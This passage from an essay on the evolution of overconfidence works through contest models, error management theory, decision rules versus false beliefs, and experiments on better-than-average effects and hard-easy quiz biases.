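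For example, suppose effort $e$ adds $e$ to fitness and subtracts $e^2/2$, so that the best effort is 1. People who overestimate the gain by 20% and feel the loss as 25% larger than it is will choose an effort of 0.96. Their fitness is 0.499, just short of the maximum of 0.5. If they lose only the overconfidence, their effort falls to 0.8, and if they lose only the dislike of effort, it rises to 1.2. Either way, their fitness falls to 0.48. Selection that changes one trait at a time will therefore preserve both. This explains how overconfidence could persist alongside laziness. But as the psychologist Steven Pinker has objected to such theories, a lower threshold for acting would have the same effect.

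Compte and Postlewaite's mechanism is easier to turn into an evolutionary explanation, because the confident lawyer actually wins more often. But they don't model selection or explain why people perform worse when they expect to fail. If anxiety worsens performance, we might expect selection to have reduced anxiety.

It is harder to show how the pleasure of hope would lead to more offspring. Brunnermeier and Parker reply that the agents in their model are hard to exploit because their beliefs become more accurate when mistakes would do more harm, that people who take more risks do better in many economic environments, and that happiness is linked to better health. The betting example partly supports the point about risk. An optimist who stakes 64% of her wealth gains about 13% per bet on average, compared with 4% for a more cautious woman who stakes 20%. But a few lucky winners account for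 the optimist's high average. If both keep betting, the cautious woman's wealth typically grows by about 2% per bet, while the optimist's shrinks by about 11%.

If these gains and losses were in offspring, selection would favor optimists when each individual's luck was independent, but would favor individuals with accurate beliefs when the whole population shared the same luck, as in a drought. In both cases, optimism helps or harms by leading individuals to take larger risks. The pleasure of hope makes no difference unless it improves health.

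### Experiments that raise or lower confidence

Confident people often do well, but that may be because able people have reason to be confident. To test whether confidence itself helps, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, told some people, chosen at random, that they would probably get 70% of the answers right on a coming test, and told the others 30%. The feedback changed the scores people expected to get by about 22 percentage points on the first two tests below. Other participants, who knew how the experiment worked, predicted its effect on actual scores.

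| Task | Told to expect a high score | Told to expect a low score | Predicted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages from photographs (102 people) | 42.7% | 39.4% | 60.7% and 46.5% |
| Mathematics, online (203 people) | 45.3% | 44.0% | 67.3% and 54.9% |
| Mathematics, in person (about 110 students) | 54.4% | 54.0% | 75.6% and 46.7% |

None of the differences in actual scores was statistically significant. In another mathematics experiment, the people with low expectations scored higher, probably because they happened to be better at mathematics already. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, which could have been up to about 7 points in the online mathematics test. But the results don't support the idea that confidence directly improves performance, at least on short tests where people have little reason to be afraid.

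Confidence made people persist longer in an experiment by Tenney and colleagues. They gave 310 people 12 pictures from *Where's Waldo?*, each with one small figure to find in a crowd, and let them give up on a picture at any time. People told they were good at the task searched for 15.0 minutes on average, compared with 12.4 minutes for those told they were bad at it. The first group found Waldo 5.6 times and the second 5.3 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Searching for a fifth longer therefore brought little benefit, whereas Bénabou and Tirole's theory requires the extra effort to be worthwhile.

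Chen and Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Looking at the Bright Side*, tested the reverse prediction, that accurate feedback reduces effort. They paid 180 people to drag sliders to the middle of a scale on a computer screen without seeing the exact position. Participants positioned about 39 of 220 sliders correctly but typically believed they had got about 107 right. A randomly chosen half then learned their true scores, and everyone could do up to 20 more screens of sliders or leave early. The feedback made overconfident people less confident, and they did less work. Among those who received no feedback, each extra 10 points in believed success rate went with about 2.6 more screens, though this is only a correlation.

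This supports the link between confidence and effort but doesn't show that overconfidence was good for the participants. Someone paid for each correct slider has good reason to leave early when she learns that she gets most of them wrong. To support Bénabou and Tirole's theory, an experiment would have to show that the people who quit had earlier wanted to finish the work.

Extra effort may also benefit other people. Bruhin, Petros and Santos-Pinto (2024), in *The Role of Self-Confidence in Teamwork*, used easy and hard quizzes to raise or lower people's confidence before they worked in teams. Overconfident people worked harder, left less of the work to their teammates and raised the team's revenue. Selection would favor them only if they also did better than the average person after subtracting the burden of their extra effort, as the overconfident hunter did.

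Overconfidence can even misdirect effort. A farmer who overrates his skill may blame a poor harvest on the soil and stop looking after good land. In *The Dark Side of Overconfidence*, Drobner and Orhun (2023) planned an experiment with 2,000 Americans on this kind of mistaken inference.

Persistence is also harmful when the task is hopeless. In *Confidence Freeze* (2026), people who had succeeded early tended to persist despite later losses, for 3.2 trials on average. In a second experiment that explicitly showed participants their results over time, similar people persisted for only 2.1 trials. This suggests that clear feedback can reduce the persistence that early success produces, though other differences between the experiments may have contributed.

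## Whether an unbiased agent with a different decision rule does as well

In Johnson and Fowler's contest model, an agent claims a resource when it thinks itself the stronger. Let $s$ be its perceived advantage, which is its own true capability minus the capability it sees in its rival, and let $t$ be the advantage it requires before it claims. With a confidence bias of $k$, it claims if

$$s + k > t.$$

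Johnson and Fowler let selection change the bias $k$ but held the threshold $t$ at zero. An agent with $k = \varepsilon$ and $t = 0$ claims the resource whenever $s$ is above $-\varepsilon$. So does an agent with $k = 0$ and $t = -\varepsilon$, which judges itself accurately but will take on rivals that look up to $\varepsilon$ stronger. The two agents make the same choice at every value of $s$, so they get into the same fights and leave the same number of offspring. In the worked case ($r = 2$, $c = 1$, $\varepsilon = 1$), each earns 0.523 against rivals of either type.

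Only the difference between $k$ and $t$ affects fitness. An agent that subtracted $k$ from its rival's capability, instead of adding it to its own, would also behave identically, so overrating oneself and underrating one's rival are equivalent in the model.

Van Veelen and Nowak (2011) raised this issue in *Evolution: Selection for Positive Illusions*, a commentary that *Nature* published with the model. They wrote that the winning strategy "can be wired into the brain in two ways". An animal could overestimate its strength and fight only when it thinks it is stronger, or it could see itself accurately and fight even opponents who seem slightly stronger. They left the question of which describes people to later studies.

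The equivalence does not cover cases where rivals or an audience respond to the belief itself.

### An accurate agent that can choose any rule

An accurate agent can sometimes do better than the overconfident one. Consider a Bayesian, which combines what it sees with how common each size of advantage is, and so has the most accurate belief the evidence allows. If rivals can't see what a newcomer believes, its payoff depends only on the values of $s$ at which it claims. A Bayesian newcomer can claim at exactly the values where claiming raises its average payoff. No other rule has a higher average payoff, so the Bayesian does at least as well as the overconfident agent.

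In the worked case, a claim against the overconfident residents is worth −1 to a newcomer that is the weaker, 1.5 to one that is stronger by less than 2, and 2 to one that is stronger by more. A perceived advantage of $s$ means that the true advantage is either $s-1$ or $s+1$. When $s$ is between −1 and 1, the newcomer is the weaker in one of these cases and the stronger in the other. If $\varphi$ is the standard normal density, claiming pays when

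$$1.5\,\varphi(s+1) > \varphi(s-1), \quad \text{or} \quad s < \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1.5 \approx 0.20.$$

The best rule is therefore:

| Perceived advantage $s$ | Average value of a claim | Bayesian | Overconfident resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | −1 | withdraws | withdraws |
| −1 to 0.20 | positive | claims | claims |
| 0.20 to 1 | negative | withdraws | claims |
| Above 1 | 1.5 to 2 | claims | claims |

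The Bayesian earns about 0.598, compared with the residents' 0.523. The unbiased newcomer in the original model had the same information but earned only 0.335, because it had to use the residents' rule. The model's overconfident population is therefore stable against agents with other values of $k$, but not against an unbiased agent that can choose its own rule. The 0.598 figure applies while such agents are rare, since the mix of opponents would change as these agents spread.

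Under this rule, the Bayesian fights rivals that look slightly stronger and avoids some that look weaker, because errors in this version are always exactly one unit. A rival that looks half a unit weaker is really either half a unit stronger or one and a half units weaker, and the smaller difference is more common. Withdrawing from such rivals, which happens in 19% of encounters, accounts for the Bayesian's whole advantage over the residents.

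With normally distributed errors, the oddity disappears and so does the Bayesian's advantage. The weaker a rival looks, the more likely it is to be weaker and to leave, so the value of a claim rises steadily with $s$ and the best rule is a single cutoff. For the same $r$, $c$ and $\varepsilon$, the stable bias is about 0.66. A Bayesian among agents with that bias does best by claiming whenever $s$ is above −0.66, as they do, and so earns the same as they do. At the cutoff, it estimates a 32% chance that it is the stronger. It can accept these odds because its rival leaves about a fifth of the time.

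So in the more realistic version of the model, a false belief and a lower threshold do equally well under selection. The false belief helps only an agent that has the wrong threshold. The deer that could win 7 units or lose 3 should fight when his chance is above 30%. If he uses that rule but overrates his chance by 20 percentage points, he will fight when his true chance is 25%, and lose half a unit on average.

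### Other decisions that use the same belief

In *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, a commentary on von Hippel and Trivers's theory, Pinker (2011) objected to treating false beliefs as a source of motivation. He imagined a risky venture that is a good bet despite having a 35% chance of success. One person acts only on chances above 50%, so he has evolved to believe falsely that his chance is 70%. Another knows that his chance is 35% and acts on anything above 30%. Both take the venture, and Pinker saw no reason why evolution would produce the first mind instead of the second.

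He prefers the second because a mind uses the same belief for more than one decision. Someone who always dresses too warmly could set his thermometer to read 70°F when it is really 65°F. He would then dress correctly, but on a 30°F night the thermometer would read 35°F, and he would leave his potted plants outside to freeze. He should instead change his rule about sweaters.

The deluded person in Pinker's example faces a similar problem if he can insure the venture. Suppose insurance costs 40 units and pays 100 if the venture fails. The chance of failure is 65%, so the insurance pays 65 on average, for an average gain of 25. But he believes the chance is 30%, so he declines it. The person with the accurate belief takes the same venture and buys the insurance.

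Pinker added that if a belief affects only one decision, the mind doesn't need the belief, because evolution could combine it with the decision rule into a reflex. The agents in the contest model make only one decision, so we could equally well describe them as overconfident or as having a reflex to attack any rival that doesn't look much stronger.

The deer shows what happens when the stakes vary. Suppose that half his contests are over females, with the payoffs above, and half are over a patch of grass, where winning is worth 1 and losing still sets him back 3. He should fight for the grass only if his chance is above 75%. If rivals always fight and his true chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, his average payoffs are:

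| Belief and rule | Females | Grass | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, thresholds of 30% and 75% | 2.45 | 0.13 | 1.29 |
| Accurate, threshold of 50% for both | 2.25 | 0.00 | 1.13 |
| Overrates himself by 20 points, threshold of 50% for both | 2.45 | −0.28 | 1.09 |
| Overrates himself by 7 points, threshold of 50% for both | 2.37 | −0.08 | 1.14 |

A bias of 20 points makes him behave perfectly in contests over females, but he loses more over grass than he gains over females. The best compromise is a bias of about 7 points, which recovers only a tenth of what he loses by using one threshold. He could keep the 20-point bias and still earn 1.29 by raising his thresholds to 50% for females and 95% for grass. But he would need a corrected rule for every other decision that depended on his strength, including decisions his ancestors never faced.

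Pinker accepted that a false belief could be worthwhile if it deceived others. He objected only to explanations of optimism and confidence in which there is nobody else to deceive, such as Bénabou and Tirole's theory of motivation.

### What error management theory establishes

The best-known general argument for adaptive bias, error management theory, concerns decisions where one mistake does more harm than the other. In an example from Haselton and Nettle, an animal sees something that could be a snake or a stick. Jumping away from a stick reduces its fitness by 1 unit, while ignoring a snake could reduce it by 50. If $p$ is the chance of a snake, the animal should jump when $50p > 1-p$, or when $p$ is above about 2%. When $p$ is near that threshold, the animal will jump away from about fifty sticks for every snake.

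More generally, if the worse mistake does $z$ times as much harm as the other, an agent should act to avoid it when the chance of danger exceeds $1/(1+z)$. This follows from McKay and Efferson's model if we leave out the random variation in choices that they allow. They stress that small differences in harm can have large effects. Raising $z$ from 1 to 2 lowers the threshold from 50% to 33%, but raising it from 10 to 20 lowers the threshold only from 9% to 5%.

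None of this requires the animal to overestimate the chance of a snake. McKay and Efferson describe a man who approaches any woman he thinks has at least a 1% chance of being interested. If 2% of women are interested and he knows it, he approaches all of them and 98% reject him. His behavior looks deluded even though his beliefs are correct.

They trace the confusion to Haselton and Nettle's definition of adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". By that definition, the man believes that every woman he meets is interested in him, and anyone who buys fire insurance believes that their house will burn down. With belief so defined, the theory establishes that selection favors lopsided errors, which standard decision theory already implies.

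Marshall and colleagues make the same distinction when they write that "outcome biases are suboptimal, yet cognitive biases can be optimal". An outcome bias is a departure from the best behavior, so selection should oppose it. An individual with a cognitive bias can still behave in the best possible way if something else in its mind offsets the bias. They add that cognitive biases are hard to study because only the affected individual experiences them. They suggest modeling how the mechanisms behind behavior limit what can evolve.

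Johnson and colleagues illustrate error management with smoke alarms, which manufacturers make so sensitive that burnt toast sets them off. The example shows why false alarms are worth tolerating, but it fits the critics' account better than the theory of false beliefs, because manufacturers make an alarm more sensitive by lowering the threshold of smoke that triggers it.

### Boldness from an inflated prize

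A bold act also has more than two possible explanations. McKay and Efferson show that an agent will take more care to avoid the worse mistake if it raises its estimate of the danger, its estimate of how much worse that mistake is, or its confidence that the two mistakes differ in harm. Any combination of these changes can produce the same behavior, and one of them can even have the opposite effect if the others more than make up for it. We can therefore infer very little about an animal's beliefs from the fact that it takes many risks.

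A simulation published four months before Johnson and Fowler's model shows how another belief can have the same effect as overconfidence. In *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions*, Dugatkin and Dugatkin (2011) simulated 2,809 animals on a grid, where neighbors met over items of food worth between 0 and 100 units. Each animal fought if it thought the item was worth more than 50. Some valued food accurately, while others overvalued or undervalued it, either always or only when they were hungry or well fed.

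An animal got 75% of the food if it won a fight or if its opponent declined to fight. The loser of a fight could lose part of what it had already eaten. If neither animal was willing to fight, they shared the food equally. In all 360 runs, a strategy of overvaluing food took over the whole population. In 269 runs the animals that took over always overvalued food, and in the other 91 they overvalued it only when hungry.

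Overvaluing could also spread when rare. Dugatkin and Dugatkin started with 1% overvaluers in a population where everyone else was accurate, and overvaluing took over in at least 30% of runs at every setting. A strategy with no advantage would take over in about 1% of runs.

These animals did not estimate their own strength, so they could not be overconfident about it. They fought more because they overvalued the prize. An animal that overvalues food by 25% sees an item worth 40 as worth 50, so with a threshold of 50 it fights for the same items as an accurate animal with a threshold of 40. The simulation did not include that accurate animal, just as Johnson and Fowler left out an accurate agent with a lower threshold. Dugatkin and Dugatkin accept that overvaluing may succeed only because it leads to more fights, but they reply that any model of fighting needs some variable to determine the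 decision, and that an animal's estimate of the prize is one candidate.

Van Veelen and Nowak suggested another way overconfidence could evolve. People who overrate their skill at roulette lose on average, but the biggest winners are likely to be among them because they play the most. If only the top performers reproduce, or only the most successful traders are promoted, selection could favor overconfidence even though it lowers the average payoff. But a gambler who knew the odds and enjoyed large risks would do just as well, so this too is an argument for bold acts, not specifically for overconfidence.

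### Why evolution might have used a false belief anyway

The objections so far compare a biased agent with one that has the best possible decision rule. Johnson and colleagues reply that evolution may not have been able to build an agent with the best rule. People have to judge many probabilities and payoffs at once, often without accurate information, and experiments suggest that they are poor at combining evidence as a Bayesian would. If perfect decisions are out of reach, we should compare a false belief with the other imperfect solutions that evolution could have produced.

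McKay and Efferson agree that the argument needs a constraint of this kind. When judging when an approaching object will arrive, it is better to expect it too early than too late, but best to estimate the time accurately and prepare in advance. Estimates that are wrong in the safer direction help only if accurate ones are unavailable. McKay and Efferson suggest that accurate inference might need too much brain tissue, or that improving it for one task might worsen it for another. The second suggestion fits poorly with the view, common among evolutionary psychologists, that the mind consists of specialized parts that selection can improve separately.

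Some evidence suggests that evolution distorted how people perceive approaching sounds. Haselton and Nettle describe experiments in which John Neuhoff moved loudspeakers on cables, and listeners judged sounds that were getting louder to be closer than equally distant sounds that were getting quieter. A low threshold for taking cover would not by itself produce this pattern, because the listeners were reporting where the sound was. The finding makes adaptive false beliefs more plausible in general, although hearing an approaching object is very different from judging one's own ability to win a fight.

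Johnson and colleagues argue that a biased belief may be faster, less demanding and easier to evolve. They also suggest that it might be the best solution evolution could reach by small steps. But a biased agent is no faster or less demanding than an accurate agent with a shifted threshold, which needs no extra arithmetic.

A better argument for overconfidence is that it could evolve more easily, because a change in one belief can alter many decisions at once. Pinker treats this as a drawback, but it would be an advantage if most of an animal's decision rules made it too timid. Compared with accurate beliefs and a fixed 50% threshold, a 20-point bias gains the deer 0.20 per contest over females and loses him 0.28 per contest over grass, so he benefits overall if more than about 58% of his contests are over females. Lowering the threshold for each kind of valuable contest would be better still,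 but it might take many separate mutations.

The argument about small steps can explain why overconfidence would persist once it had evolved. Suppose everyone in the worked case has $k = 1$ and $t = 0$, and earns 0.523. A mutant that loses only its bias becomes too timid and earns 0.335, while one that keeps its bias but lowers its threshold to −1 becomes too bold and earns 0.341. A mutant has to make both changes at once to become accurate without earning less.

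Such dead ends could last indefinitely. Ely (2011), in *Kludged*, models how evolution accumulates kludges, small adaptations that compensate for a basic design flaw without removing it. In his model, behavior can stay suboptimal forever, even though large innovations keep occurring. Herold and Netzer (2023), in *Second-best probability weighting*, explain that this happens because small improvements that take the rest of the design as given are much more likely than a complete redesign.

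Sexual reproduction makes the redesign harder still. Herold and Netzer note that in Waldman's model, which paired overconfidence with a dislike of effort, a mutant free of both biases can't invade because mating breaks up its combination of traits. The same would happen in the contest model. If an accurate mutant with a threshold of −1 mates with an overconfident resident, and each trait comes from either parent with equal probability, half the offspring inherit a mismatched pair. The offspring earn about 0.43 on average, while each parent earned 0.523.

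However, accurate animals would be protected in the same way. If everyone started with accurate beliefs and a threshold of −1, an overconfident mutant with a threshold of zero would have equally mismatched offspring. These arguments explain how either solution could persist, but not why evolution would have reached overconfidence first. If animals began with accurate beliefs and a threshold of zero, lowering the threshold would be as small a step as raising confidence.

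### When one bias corrects another

A false belief is easier to explain if some other part of the mind came first and could not easily change. Herold and Netzer make this kind of argument about probabilities. People tend to act as if small chances were larger than they are and large chances smaller. They also have an S-shaped response to gains and losses, so gaining 16 units doesn't feel sixteen times as good as gaining 1. Herold and Netzer take this response as given and ask which beliefs about probability would lead to the best choices.

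Suppose someone feels gains and losses as the square roots of their sizes. She is offered a bet with a 10% chance of gaining 16 units and a 90% chance of losing 1. The bet is worth 0.7 units on average, but she weighs $0.1 \times 4$ against $0.9 \times 1$ and declines. If she believed the chance of winning was 25%, she would weigh $0.25 \times 4$ against $0.75 \times 1$ and accept. She makes the right choice about every bet of this kind if the odds she perceives are the square root of the true odds. For most other ways of feeling gains and losses, no distortion of probability corrects every choice.

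If losses also feel twice as bad as gains of the same size, the best beliefs become optimistic. She would turn down an even chance of gaining 1.5 or losing 1, though the bet is worth 0.25 on average. She would accept it if she believed her chance of winning was 67%, and that belief would correct her choices about even bets in general. Correcting the belief to 50% without reducing her fear of losses would make her decisions worse.

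Herold and Netzer suggest that our response to gains and losses may have evolved before our ability to reason about explicit probabilities, which would explain why the newer ability had to adapt to the older one. A similar explanation for contests is doubtful, because it would require animals to have an old and rigid rule of fighting only when they think they are stronger, while their opinion of themselves can evolve freely. An animal that fights harder for food when it is hungry already adjusts its behavior to the stakes. Dugatkin and Dugatkin point out that models of fighting generally assume that animals weigh both their chance of winning and the value of the prize.

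Loss aversion is a more promising candidate for the older bias. It makes people too timid in many different decisions, so a general rise in confidence could partly correct all of them. We would still need to explain why people evolved to be too afraid of losses. Dawson and de Meza proposed the reverse order, in which overconfidence came first, as a signal, and caution offsets some of the harm it does.

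Fox (2024) proposes that people inherit an ability to adjust how much evidence they require, using experience and what they learn from others about the harm each mistake would do. This would be more flexible than a fixed bias or a fixed threshold. Such a person would become bold in contests where boldness had proved worthwhile and cautious elsewhere, without needing a false belief in either case.

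### Evidence that could separate belief from rule

We can tell a false belief from a bold decision rule only when the two lead to different acts. McKay and Efferson show how easily an experiment can fail to separate them. In their example, Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett had people search for fruit on a computer and guess whether each attempt would succeed, with equal pay for every correct guess. People guessed as if successes came in streaks, although the sequence was as random as coin tosses. Because the pay was equal, they can't have been guarding against the more harmful mistake. But every way of guessing earns the same on average in a random sequence, so even someone who knew it was random might have guessed streaks. McKay and Efferson suggest using a sequence in which successes tend to be followed by failures, so that people who guess streaks lose money.

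We can apply the same principle to contests by asking people to make several decisions that depend on the same belief. Consider two wrestlers who each have a 40% chance of winning a match. One knows this and fights when his chance is above 30%. The other thinks his chance is 60% and fights when he thinks it is above 50%. They would choose as follows:

| Decision | Accurate belief, bold rule | Inflated belief |
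|---|---|---|
| Enter a match where winning is worth 7 and losing −3 | enters | enters |
| Choose between $10 if he wins and $10 if a coin lands heads | coin | his own win |
| Choose between $10 if his rival wins and $10 if a coin lands heads | his rival's win | coin |

An observer can distinguish the two wrestlers by their choices between tickets, though not by the match. Both tickets offer the same prize, so a taste for risk or a fear of losing should not affect the choice. If the experimenter replaces the coin with lotteries that have other chances of winning, the chance at which each man switches shows how likely he thinks he is to win the match. The accurate wrestler should prefer the lottery once its chance exceeds 40%, and the overconfident one only once it exceeds 60%.

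A man might also bet on himself out of pride. To check for this, the experimenter could raise the prize. Suppose the accurate wrestler, who puts his chance of winning at 40%, values backing himself at an extra $2. With a $10 prize, betting on himself is worth $6 to him and betting on the coin is worth $5, so he bets on himself. With a $100 prize, the values are $42 and $50, so he bets on the coin. The wrestler with the inflated belief would still bet on himself whatever the prize, because he thinks he has a 60% chance of winning.

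People may still apply old rules in new situations. In *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues argue that animals evolved rules suited to natural conditions, where food comes in clumps and good and bad periods tend to last. The same rules can make animals look irrational in an experiment without those patterns. Starlings and honeybees, for instance, respond to a change in reward partly according to what they had before, which is useful if the past helps to predict the future. Fawcett and colleagues deliberately make no claim about what the animals believe. A wrestler might likewise treat a bet on his match as part of the match and follow a rule that evolved for fighting.

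It would therefore help to add decisions that depend on his belief about winning but don't resemble a contest, such as how much to pay for insurance against an injury that is more likely if he loses. If he is overconfident, he should both bet too much on himself and buy too little insurance, and the two choices should imply roughly the same inflated chance of winning. If he only has a bold rule for fights, he should buy the right amount of insurance.

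An animal's behavior outside contests may depend on the same judgment of its own strength. A deer that overrates his strength in general should also misjudge which streams he can jump or how long he can outrun a wolf. If he is bold with rivals but judges streams accurately, he may instead have a bold rule for contests, underrate other males, or overvalue the prize. A researcher could separate these explanations by varying the prize and the rival independently. A deer that overvalues females should be too bold only when competing for them, while one that underrates his rivals should also be too bold when competing for grass.

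## Whether measured human overconfidence is a real bias

Most of the evidence that people overrate themselves comes from asking them how they compare with others. In the best-known study, *Are we all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers?*, Svenson (1981) asked 161 people in Sweden and the United States to rank their driving within their group. Among the Americans, 88% put themselves in the safer half and 93% in the more skillful half. The Swedish figures were 77% and 69%. In *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers*, Koppel, Andersson and colleagues (2023) repeated the study online with 1,203 Americans. On Svenson's scale, more than 90% ranked themselves above the middle for both safety and skill.

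If every driver knew exactly how safe he was, and a large majority still placed themselves in the safer half, many of them would have to be deluded, because only half of all drivers can be in it.

### How most drivers can rationally think they are above average

Suppose half of all drivers are good and have a 10% chance of crashing in their first year, while the other half are bad and have a 50% chance. New drivers know these figures but not which kind they are, so each starts with a 50% chance of being good. After a year, 70% of them have not crashed. For those drivers, the chance of being good is now

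$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.45}{0.70} \approx 64\%.$$

So 70% of drivers correctly infer that they are probably in the better half, because not having crashed is slightly good news about their driving. The 30% who crashed have had very bad news, and they put their chance of being good at only 17%. Averaged over all drivers, the chance is 50%, which is exactly the share of good drivers.

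Benoît and Dubra (2011), in *Apparent Overconfidence*, show that surveys asking people to rank themselves against the median cannot by themselves establish overconfidence. Any share of a population below 100% could rationally rank itself above the median. Conversely, when a task is so hard that most people fail, most people can rationally conclude that they are probably below average.

More detailed rankings can reveal a bias, because rational beliefs have to satisfy a limit. Suppose a share $x$ of the population believe that they each have at least a chance $q$ of being in the top share $y$. If their beliefs are correct on average, at least $qx$ of the population really are in that top group, so

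$$qx \le y.$$

If a driver who ranks himself in the top 30% means that he is more likely than not to belong there, $q$ is one half. At most 60% of drivers can then rationally make that claim. In general, up to twice as many people can rationally place themselves in a top group as actually belong to it.

| Drivers and question | Top group | Share who claimed to be in it | Rational limit |
|---|---|---|---|
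| Svenson's Swedes, safety | 40% | 66% | 80% |
| Svenson's Americans, safety | 30% | 82.5% | 60% |
| Svenson's Americans, skill | 20% | 46% | 40% |
| Koppel and colleagues, safety | 30% | 71% | 60% |
| Koppel and colleagues, skill | 30% | 61% | 60% |

Benoît and Dubra (2007) pointed out in *Overconfidence?* that the Swedish answers, which researchers have cited for decades as proof of overconfidence, are within the limit. The American answers about skill are barely above it, and in Svenson's sample they came from only about forty people. But American drivers' answers about their own safety clearly exceed the limit in both studies.

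Even that excess may not reflect bias. The limit assumes that people rank themselves by the median of their beliefs, but they might use the mean. If 60% of drivers score 50 on a safety scale and 40% score 100, a driver who knows nothing about his own safety expects to score 70, which would beat 60% of drivers. If no driver knows his own score, they could all rank themselves this way. Benoît and Dubra prove that any set of rankings is consistent with rational beliefs if people answer by the mean. Drivers may also disagree about what safe driving is, in which case a slow, careful driver and a fast one with quick reflexes could each rank first by their own standard. Koppel and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis of 124 articles that found a large and robust better-than-average effect, but more surveys with the same ambiguity can't establish whether the beliefs are false.

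### Tests that escape the objection

A better test is to ask people for the probability that they are in the top half. If they are rational, their answers must average 50%, as they do for the drivers above, however the evidence about themselves is distributed. Merkle and Weber (2011), in *True Overconfidence*, asked participants for their complete beliefs about where they stood in the population. The answers were inconsistent with rational use of information and showed considerable overplacement, both in the group as a whole and in individuals.

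Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013), in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, used bets much like the wrestlers' choice between tickets. They recruited people through Carnegie Mellon University, showed them sample questions from an easy quiz of logic and mathematics, and let them choose between winning $10 by doing well and winning $10 by drawing a blue poker chip. The 129 people who made every choice bet as follows:

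| Bet on their own score | Chance of winning with the chips | Share who bet on themselves | Rational limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 50% | 74% | just under 100% |
| Top half | 60% | 64% | 83% |
| Top 30% | 50% | 52% | 60% |

All three results are within the limits, so the bets alone show no bias, but the scores do. People who would rather bet on reaching the top 30% than take an even chance should think they are at least 50% likely to succeed, so at least half of them should have succeeded. Only 33% did, and in a rational population a shortfall that large would occur less than 1% of the time.

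In a second experiment, 74 people stated their chance of finishing in the top half, and were paid in a way that made an honest answer the most profitable. The average was 67%, when it should have been 50%, or at most about 52% because of rounding. Of those who put their chance at 80% or more, 58% finished in the top half. In the 2009 version of the paper, which reported a single experiment, Benoît, Dubra and Moore could not reject the hypothesis that people's beliefs were rational.

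Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias*, tested 1,063 trainee truck drivers in the American Midwest, most of whom took both an IQ test and a numeracy test. The trainees guessed which fifth of their group they would score in, and earned $2 for a correct guess. They compared themselves with twenty or thirty people they had known for more than a week, so they didn't have to imagine an average stranger. Well over 60% chose the top two fifths.

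The fact that many trainees ranked themselves at the top is weak evidence of bias, because a trainee asked to name one fifth should pick the likeliest. Someone could reasonably name the top fifth while giving it only a 25% chance. But if the trainees' beliefs were rational, those who named a given fifth should have belonged to it more often than to any other. Burks and colleagues found that they were generally more likely to come from a lower one.

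The trainees may have exaggerated on purpose, since a wrong guess cost them only $2. Of those who scored above the median on a personality scale for social dominance, 55% put themselves in the top fifth for IQ, compared with 33% of the rest, although only 20% of each group belonged there. Trivers's theory requires the dominant trainees to believe what they said, and the data don't establish that they did.

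The students' bets have a similar weakness, because people like to bet on themselves. In the second experiment, overstating one's chance by 30 percentage points lowered the expected payment by less than 54 cents, so participants could do this at little expense. The loss in the first experiment was as much as $3, which makes pride a less convincing explanation there. Alternatively, participants may have known their own abilities but misjudged how well the quiz would measure them. If scores had been pure luck, only 30% of any group would have reached the top 30%, however accurately its members judged their logical ability.

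Benoît and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments, one by Jeremy Clark and Lana Friesen and the other by Moore and Healy, that used a sound test and found no overplacement. Benoît and colleagues conclude that it is still uncertain how common or large overplacement is. On balance, the evidence suggests that it is real on some easy tasks, but much smaller than the surveys of drivers imply.

### Hard quizzes and easy quizzes

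Moore and Healy explain why people tend to overrate their scores on hard tasks but overrate their rank on easy ones. People know only roughly how well they have done and even less about how others have done, so they rely partly on what they expected beforehand, and more so when they judge others.

Let a quiz-taker's score be $S + L$, where $S$ is the average score on the quiz and $L$ is her own skill or luck relative to the average. She doesn't see this score. She has an impression of it, $y$, which is right on average but includes some error. Let $m$ be the score she expected before the quiz, and let $v_S$, $v_L$ and $v_E$ be the variances of the quiz's average, individual differences and the error. Her best estimates are

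$$\text{own score} = m + \frac{v_S + v_L}{v_S + v_L + v_E}(y - m), \qquad \text{another's score} = m + \frac{v_S}{v_S + v_L + v_E}(y - m).$$

Suppose she expected 5 out of 10, and the variances are 4, 2 and 2. Her estimate of her own score then moves three-quarters of the way from 5 to her impression, and her estimate of someone else's score moves half of the way. If the quiz is easy and people average 9, a typical person estimates 8 for herself and 7 for others, so she underrates her score by one point and overrates her advantage by one point. If the quiz is hard and people average 1, she estimates 2 for herself and 3 for others, and both errors reverse. Her method is the best available and has no bias over the full range of quizzes, but an experimenter who uses only easy quizzes, or only hard ones, will still measure a bias.

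To test this, Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 ten-question trivia quizzes each, and paid them for accurate predictions of their own scores and those of a randomly chosen earlier participant. Before each quiz, people expected on average to get 5.36 questions right and expected the other person to get the same. After answering, but before learning the results, their estimates were:

| Quiz | Average score | Estimate of own score | Error in own score | Error in advantage over the other person |
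|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | 8.64 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
| Medium | 5.92 | 5.93 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | 1.50 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

The errors did not shrink over the 18 quizzes, even though people saw the results each time. Moore and Healy expected this, because someone who already makes the best use of the evidence has little to learn from feedback.

The same reasoning explains why experienced drivers think they are better than average while beginners, who find driving hard, think they are worse. It also explains why smokers can overestimate their own risk of lung cancer and still believe they are safer than other smokers, because they overestimate other smokers' risk even more.

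Other statistical effects make the contrast between hard and easy tasks look larger than it is. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that researchers have given these effects too little attention. People cannot underestimate a score of zero or overestimate a perfect score. Researchers also usually define overconfidence as average confidence minus the share of correct answers, so when people get a question wrong by bad luck, the question looks harder and the people look more overconfident.

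The choice of questions also affects how overconfident people appear. Rome is farther north than New York, but most people think the opposite because New York's winters are colder. A quiz full of such questions will make people look overconfident, although the cues they rely on are usually right. Moore and Healy note that overconfidence falls when researchers choose questions at random from a familiar subject. In *The three faces of overconfidence*, Collins quotes a review that calls the evidence that people overestimate their performance "thin and inconsistent".

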